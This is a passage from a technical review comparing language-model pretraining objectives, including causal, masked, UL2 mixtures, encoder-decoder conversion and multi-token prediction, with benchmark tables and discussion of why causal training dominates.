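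Repeated data is the weakest alternative explanation for U-PaLM's improvement. Tay and colleagues deliberately reused PaLM's training data so that new information couldn't account for the gains. U-PaLM may therefore have seen some text again, but it trained on only 1.3 billion additional tokens. They also cite an earlier continuation of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, in which repeated text helped slightly, but less than fresh text did.

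### Turning Gemma models into encoder-decoders

T5Gemma, the model family in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, changes the architecture as well as the objective. Zhang and colleagues copied the weights of a trained Gemma 2 decoder into both an encoder and a decoder, gave the encoder bidirectional attention, and continued training for up to 2 trillion tokens. When the encoder and decoder were the same size, the new model matched the original's performance after tens of billions of tokens.

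Gemma 2 converted to an encoder-decoder model, with 2 billion parameters in each half, averaged 49.7 after prefix language modelling, compared with 47.9 for the original. Training the original on another 6 trillion tokens raised its average only to 48.6, so extra training accounts for less than half of the gain. The converted version whose encoder kept causal attention scored below the original, so the new objective and the additional parameters weren't enough without bidirectional attention.

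The averages also hide losses. These are few-shot scores for the original decoders and the models converted with prefix language modelling.

| Test | 2B original | 2B converted | 9B original | 9B converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 40.2 | 51.9 | 68.9 | 74.7 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 53.3 | 61.4 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | 51.9 | 46.8 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
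| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 51.2 | 76.6 | 75.2 |

The converted models became better at reasoning and reading and worse at recalling facts, especially at the smaller size. *T5Gemma 2* reports a similar loss after converting Gemma 3 models with UL2. At the 4-billion-parameter size, the DROP score rose from 60.3 to 66.7, while the TriviaQA score fell from 65.7 to 53.1. Those models also learned to process images, which may have contributed.

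Zhang and colleagues compared prefix language modelling with UL2, but only the prefix models used distillation (learning from another model's predictions). *T5Gemma 2* comes closer to a fair test because it adds distillation to UL2 as well.

| Parameters per half | Prefix, with distillation | UL2, with distillation | UL2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 30.1 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| 1 billion | 38.8 | 40.2 | 39.8 |

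When both objectives use distillation, UL2 leads by 0.4 and 1.4 points. However, these scores are from before instruction tuning, and in the first study prefix language modelling had its main advantage after tuning. No experiment has compared the two objectives after instruction tuning with equal distillation.

### Causal training first, masked training afterwards

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested whether one model could combine the fast early learning of causal training with the better final results of masked training. They trained each 610-million-parameter model for 42,000 steps, or 100 billion tokens, starting with next-token prediction and then switching to masked prediction. The models divided the steps between the two objectives differently but used the same data order and learning-rate schedule. The table shows scores after fine-tuning.

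| Causal share of the steps | Text classification | Labelling words | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

The model that spent a quarter of its steps on causal training scored highest in every column. Its large lead in question answering comes mostly from ReCoRD, where scores varied erratically between models. On the two SQuAD tests alone, it averaged 75.8, compared with 74.2 for the purely masked model and 72.5 and 70.5 for the models with 50% and 75% causal training. Reading comprehension therefore seems to require a long masked phase, while a short one is enough for the other tasks.

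The two-phase model's lead also depends on the baseline. All the masked training in this table hid 40% of the tokens. A purely masked model that hid 20% scored 87.6 in classification, 92.8 in labelling words and 65.0 in question answering, which removes much of that lead, but it scored only 77.0 in retrieval. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also pretrained each model only once. They found the two-phase approach less sensitive to the masking rate, which may be as useful in practice as a slightly higher score.

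A second experiment includes the control that U-PaLM lacks. It trained finished causal and masked models for the same number of additional steps on the masked objective, so only the causal models changed objective.

| First 42,000 steps | Extra masked steps | Text classification | Labelling words | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 2,000 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
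| Masked | 22,000 | 87.5 | 92.1 | 67.7 | 80.5 |
| Causal | 2,000 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Causal | 22,000 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 66.6 | 80.7 |

After 22,000 steps, the model that had started with causal training was about a point better at classification and a point worse at question answering. A developer who needs a text encoder can therefore start from an existing causal model with little or no loss. But 2,000 steps were far too few, in contrast to the rapid gains reported for U-PaLM.

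Weller and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with models trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. They trained their finished causal models with masked prediction for another 50 billion tokens, or fewer for the largest model. On MNLI, the converted models scored about the same as before and stayed behind models that had used masked prediction throughout. Retrieval improved, but the converted model with 400 million parameters still scored 41.4, against 42.2 for the one that had used masked prediction throughout.

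The reverse conversion, from masked to next-token prediction, worked even worse for generating text. On a set of mostly generative tasks, the converted models matched purely causal ones at 68 million parameters but trailed by more than six points at 1 billion. The largest converted model solved 18.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 32.0% for the causal model. The converted model did better on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, scoring 37.0% against 27.0%.

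Weller and colleagues suspect that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' result is specific to small amounts of data, where next-token prediction benefits from scoring every token. The relative length of the second phase may also explain why the two studies' results differ. The phase lasted about 50 billion tokens in both, but that was a third of all training tokens in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study and only about 2% in Weller and colleagues'. In the smaller study, the causal model was also far behind when masked training made up less than 5% of its steps. The studies also differ in masking rate and fine-tuning, so this explanation needs a direct test.

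### What order and timing affect

The last pretraining objective strongly influences how a model responds to a prompt. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder-decoder on 38 billion tokens of span corruption and then 4 billion of language modelling. It averaged 38.6% on the EleutherAI suite, compared with 34.6% for a version trained on 84 billion tokens of span corruption alone. The advantage disappeared after multitask fine-tuning, when the encoder-decoder's T0 score was 52.6% with the language-modelling stage and 53.7% without it. A short final stage may mainly teach a model the format of ordinary text, which fine-tuning teaches anyway.

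Zhang and colleagues tested the order of objectives directly by switching between UL2 and prefix language modelling for the last 10% of T5Gemma's continued training. Ending with UL2 generally lowered scores. Ending with prefix language modelling improved results after instruction tuning, but lowered results before it and on SuperGLUE. Because the prefix stage included distillation, these effects can't be attributed to the order alone.

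The best time to switch objectives may depend on how much a model still has to learn. Tay and colleagues found that the gain from extra training on the 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 1.4 points at the earliest checkpoint to 2.9 at the last. For the 8-billion-parameter version, which they tested at seven checkpoints, the gain was largest near the middle of training and shrank as PaLM's own progress levelled off. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, training with a causal objective for the first quarter of the steps raised retrieval scores by five points in runs of 12,000 steps but hardly at all in runs of 42,000.

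Tay and colleagues describe U-PaLM's training as a possible curriculum, in which a model learns basic language before it learns to fill gaps. They also point out that it amounts to a mixture with an extremely large causal share. Testing which interpretation is right would require comparing a model that receives its denoising examples at the end of training with one that receives the same number spread throughout, which none of these studies did. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reviews the two encoder studies and the study of AntLM, a small model that alternated between causal and masked training and improved at both kinds of task, and finds that none of the three analyses why switching helps.

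The missing experiment for large models prompted with examples would start three runs from the same causal checkpoint, with the same data, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. The first run would keep next-token prediction and causal attention, the second would change only the attention pattern over the prompt, and the third would make that change and add span corruption. Testing each run with zero, one and several examples would show which change makes a model learn more from its prompt.

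## What large released models show

Most of the evidence about objectives at the largest scale comes from models released by companies and universities. A released model can show that training on a mixture remained stable and produced something useful. But there is usually no second model trained on the same data with a different objective, so readers can't tell whether the mixture caused a particular score.

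Models trained with the same objectives can differ widely in capability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were both trained with the same mix of objectives as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 76.8% on HumanEval, compared with 62.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 55.2% on a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3%. It has more than twice as many parameters, a different attention design and a new training corpus. Because differences like these can affect scores so much, a gap between two models with different objectives is weak evidence about the effect of those objectives.

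### Mixtures in GLM-130B, AlexaTM 20B and PaLM 2

In 2022 and 2023, several developers trained large models on mixtures from the start.

| Model | Architecture | Objectives | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B (2022) | One stack, bidirectional over the visible text | Filling short gaps; continuing a prefix; prompted tasks | 95% gap filling and continuation, split 30 to 70; 5% prompted tasks |
| AlexaTM 20B (2022) | Encoder-decoder | Restoring damaged text; causal language modelling | 80% and 20% |
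| PaLM 2 (2023) | Transformer, details withheld | A "tuned mixture" | Not given |

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese and English model with 130 billion parameters. The model was trained to fill short gaps covering 15% of a text and to continue texts from a random point, so about 40% of the tokens in these two tasks count toward the loss. Without examples, it correctly predicted the last word of 80.2% of LAMBADA passages, compared with 76.2% for GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues credit bidirectional attention, because the model did only about as well as GPT-3 with causal attention. That test is more informative than the comparison with GPT-3 because it keeps the weights and data fixed. But the model was trained with bidirectional attention on its context, so the switch also tested it under conditions it wasn't trained for.

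Amazon included causal language modelling in AlexaTM 20B's pretraining so that the model could learn from prompts. Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) report that it wrote better one-shot summaries than PaLM, which has 27 times as many parameters. This fits the UL2 experiments, where encoder-decoders trained on mixtures also did well at one-shot summarisation. However, Soltan and colleagues did not compare AlexaTM 20B with a causal model trained on the same data, so the advantage could come from the architecture or the corpus rather than the mixture of objectives.

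Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) cites UL2's results as the reason for using a mixture of pretraining objectives, but doesn't name the objectives or give their proportions. PaLM 2 outperformed the larger PaLM, and the report attributes this to a better balance of model size and data, a more varied corpus, and changes in architecture and objective. It doesn't say how much each contributed, so PaLM 2 is very weak evidence about how much the mixture helped, though it is good evidence that a major developer considered one worth using in a flagship model.

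### Open models of 2025 and 2026

Recent open models are mostly trained to predict the next token, often with an additional loss or rearranged text. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens and inherits fill-in-the-middle from DeepSeek-V3, which applied it to 10% of documents. DeepSeek also kept V3's multi-token prediction unchanged because it considered the method validated, so its use in V4 is not a new test.

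According to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), the MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next models also use DeepSeek's sequential design. The GLM line has therefore moved from gap filling in 2022 to next-token prediction with an added loss.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family uses multi-token prediction in its two larger models, Super and Ultra, but not in the smallest, Nano. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives both quality and speed as reasons for using it. The model's extra prediction heads share weights, which helps them draft several tokens in a row. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a head trained through all stages, then a further stage that trains it to match the main model's full next-token distribution on text the model has generated. This last stage resembles the self-distillation part of Teoh's gradient, but its purpose is to improve drafting.

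*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) also reports a matched experiment. NVIDIA trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with and without the extra loss. The loss improved all seven published scores, including by 0.9 points on WinoGrande, a test of resolving pronouns, and by 2.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The advertised average gain of 2.4% is relative to the baseline's scores, and the absolute gain is 1.6 percentage points. NVIDIA reports only one score per model and test, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Its consistency still supports DeepSeek's earlier ablation. Smaller models had shown no reliable benefit on general tests.

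*Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained on 15.2 trillion tokens with one continuation objective for text and images. Image features take the place of tokens in the sequence, and a mask determines which positions count toward the loss. The developers convert image questions and other tasks to the same format, without a chat template.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces the architecture of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but doesn't name an objective for text. In *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the model's technical report, Diogenes writes that Moonshot trained the vision component from scratch with next-token prediction. The usual approach, starting from a component trained to match images with captions, made training less stable and gave no better results on vision tests.

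Kimi K3 can also generate several tokens at once without an extra pretraining loss. In *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), LMSYS, which develops software for running language models, describes a separate drafting model it trained for K3. The drafting model raised the speed for a single request from about 113 to 423 tokens per second.

| Model | Main objective described | Additions described |
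|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Next-token prediction | Fill-in-the-middle; one extra token |
| Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra | Next-token prediction | Several extra tokens, with shared heads |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Next-token prediction | No multi-token layers |
| GLM-5 | Next-token prediction | Three drafting layers with shared weights |
| Youtu-VL 2.0 | One continuation objective for text and images | None in its description of this objective |
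| Kimi K3 | Not named in the announcement | Separate drafting model |

Some large open models, including the Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion models, also use masked diffusion. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another open model family, lists a diffusion training team among its contributors.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether these models were trained on a mixture of objectives. OpenAI has published the average next-token loss of its base models on unseen code, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls rare transparency. But outsiders can't infer the training objective from this loss, because models trained on a mixture can be scored on it too. Tay and colleagues measured the same kind of loss for their UL2 models, and the UL2 decoder did slightly better than the decoder trained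 with a causal objective.

### OpenMoE's return to causal training

*OpenMoE* describes in unusual detail how its developers adopted a mixture of pretraining objectives and later abandoned it. They first tested their design on a 650-million-parameter model, using zero-shot TriviaQA.

| Version of the small model | Exact answers | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full design, with the UL2 mixture | 1.4% | 4.5 |
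| Prefix language modelling instead of UL2 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| No code in the training data | 0.7% | 1.1 |
| One shared network instead of experts | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Different tokenizer | 2.2% | 5.7 |

The developers concluded that UL2 helped, but the other model's F1 score of zero may mean that it failed to produce answers. The comparison also did not include a causally trained model, the obvious alternative. The developers caution that the results may not hold for larger models.

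They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. UL2 seemed to speed up learning at first, but progress later became very slow. After 780 billion tokens, the team switched to causal language modelling for the rest of the run, which ended at 1.1 trillion tokens. They suggest that span corruption had become too easy. When the text on both sides of a short gap is visible, a model may soon learn most of what it can from the task.

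This is plausible, but the team changed the data at the same time. They cut code from 52% of the training mixture to 15%, partly because they thought code suited UL2 better than it suited causal training. Code is also easier to predict, since much of it consists of line breaks and indentation. Any later improvement could therefore come from the new objective, the additional ordinary text or both.

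The evidence for saturation is a curve of the model's token prediction accuracy. A plateau in this curve may only mean that an easy task left little room for improvement, while the model kept learning things useful elsewhere. Progress also slows in long runs with a single objective. Accuracy dropped sharply after the switch, which the team attributes to harder predictions and less code, so the curve can't show in which stage the model learned more. Finding out would require continuing one copy with UL2 and another with causal training, both on the new data.

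The final model's benchmark scores are also inconclusive. It answered 32.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 29.7% for OpenLLaMA-3B, a causal model trained on a similar number of tokens. But it averaged 46.1% on 13 other tasks, below OpenLLaMA's 48.7%. The developers suspect that too much code hurt its performance on those 13 tasks.

The team still considered UL2 useful early in training. They used it to train a 34-billion-parameter model for the first 50 billion of 200 billion tokens, as an easier stage before causal training. U-PaLM used the opposite order, with causal training first and UL2 second, and its largest version gained more from UL2 the longer PaLM had trained beforehand. The two results may be compatible if a model benefits from a change of task after a long period on one objective. Neither project tested this by comparing its model with one trained on a mix of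 the objectives throughout.

### Why causal training dominates

One explanation, given by both Wang and colleagues and Yi Tay, is that causal training computes a loss on every token. This argument is strongest when computing time is the constraint, because a model trained with an objective that scores only some tokens still has to process the rest.

Next-token training scores every token, but a model can learn more from each scored token under another objective, as Wang and colleagues' prefix decoder suggests, and repeated text harms masked training less. The advantage of scoring every token could therefore shrink for developers with plenty of compute but little new text. Fill-in-the-middle and multi-token prediction also keep the loss on every token, so this advantage is no reason to avoid them. That may help explain why models that otherwise use next-token training still include them.

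Another explanation is that causal attention reduces the computation needed for long conversations. Under causal attention, the stored results for a token do not change when more text arrives. LMSYS explains that a server can therefore keep one copy and share it among all requests that begin with the same text. DeepSeek stores such results on disk. If attention were bidirectional over the whole conversation, each new message would change the results for all earlier messages.

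If a conversation has ten turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, a server that reuses its earlier results processes 10,000 tokens in total. A server that starts again at every turn processes 1,000, then 2,000, and so on up to 10,000, for a total of 55,000. The saving is large in practice too. Moonshot AI charges $0.30 per million input tokens that are already stored and $3.00 per million new ones, and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work is already stored. At 90%, the average price is $0.57 per million, less than a fifth of the full price.

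These figures show why a company would want causal attention, but they don't show that caching determined the company's pretraining objective. Developers can use causal attention with span corruption, as CodeGen2 does, or with mask filling, as Zarya does. A model could also read each new message bidirectionally while leaving earlier messages unchanged. The history also suggests that caching wasn't the original reason for using causal attention. Brown and colleagues chose a causal design for GPT-3 because it made sampling and computing likelihoods easy.

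Kimi K3 shows that developers will accept more complicated caching if the benefit is large enough. In 69 of its 93 attention layers, the model overwrites a fixed-size memory at every token, so a server can't just store the results for each token. LMSYS had to save copies of the memory at selected points and rebuild much of its software around them. These copies remain valid when the conversation continues because the memory depends only on earlier text. With bidirectional attention over the whole conversation, new text would change the earlier results, so the server couldn't reuse saved copies.

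Simplicity is a third possible reason. UL2 needs several kinds of corrupted input, and its training can waste compute on padding. With a single objective, *Youtu-VL 2.0* could use one format for web pages, image questions and long documents, but its training still required choosing the proportions of text and images and how much weight to give long examples.

Developers also don't avoid complexity in general. DeepSeek-V4 combines two new kinds of compressed attention, a new way of connecting layers and several methods for preventing unstable training. A data pipeline for span corruption would add little complexity by comparison, and both *OpenBA-V2* and U-PaLM's developers found that its padding can be reduced. Simplicity probably matters most when the expected benefit of a mixture is small or uncertain.

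Instruction tuning may make the choice of objective less important. In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, the largest causal decoder had a wide zero-shot lead over the encoder-decoder but lost it after Zhang and colleagues tuned both. If tuning removes most differences, developers can choose the objective that is cheapest to train and serve.

Other results contradict this. Multitask fine-tuning put Wang and colleagues' best span-corruption model far ahead of the causal decoder on the T0 suite, and the Gemma encoder-decoder clearly led only after instruction tuning. These comparisons also changed the architecture, so they don't isolate the objective, but they give no reason to expect that tuning always makes models more alike.

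Today's tuning is also much more extensive than in those studies. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in mathematics, programming and other areas, then trains one model to imitate them all. No published experiment measures how much of a difference between pretraining objectives remains after such training. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. If he is right, recall of facts may matter more than performance straight after pretraining. The available evidence on recall favours causal models, since DeBERTa was much weaker than GPT-3 on TriviaQA, and smaller Gemma models lost factual accuracy when Google converted them into encoder-decoders.

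Developers may also lack a convincing reason to switch. DeepSeek and NVIDIA tested multi-token prediction on large models against matched baselines, but Tay and colleagues trained their 20-billion-parameter UL2 model without a matching causal model for comparison. A company planning a training run on 30 trillion tokens would take a considerable risk by adopting a mixture on that evidence. Of the four practical explanations, the loss on every token and the ability to reuse stored results have the clearest support. Causal training is popular partly because large experiments on mixtures are lacking, so its popularity is not strong evidence that a well-designed mixture would do worse.
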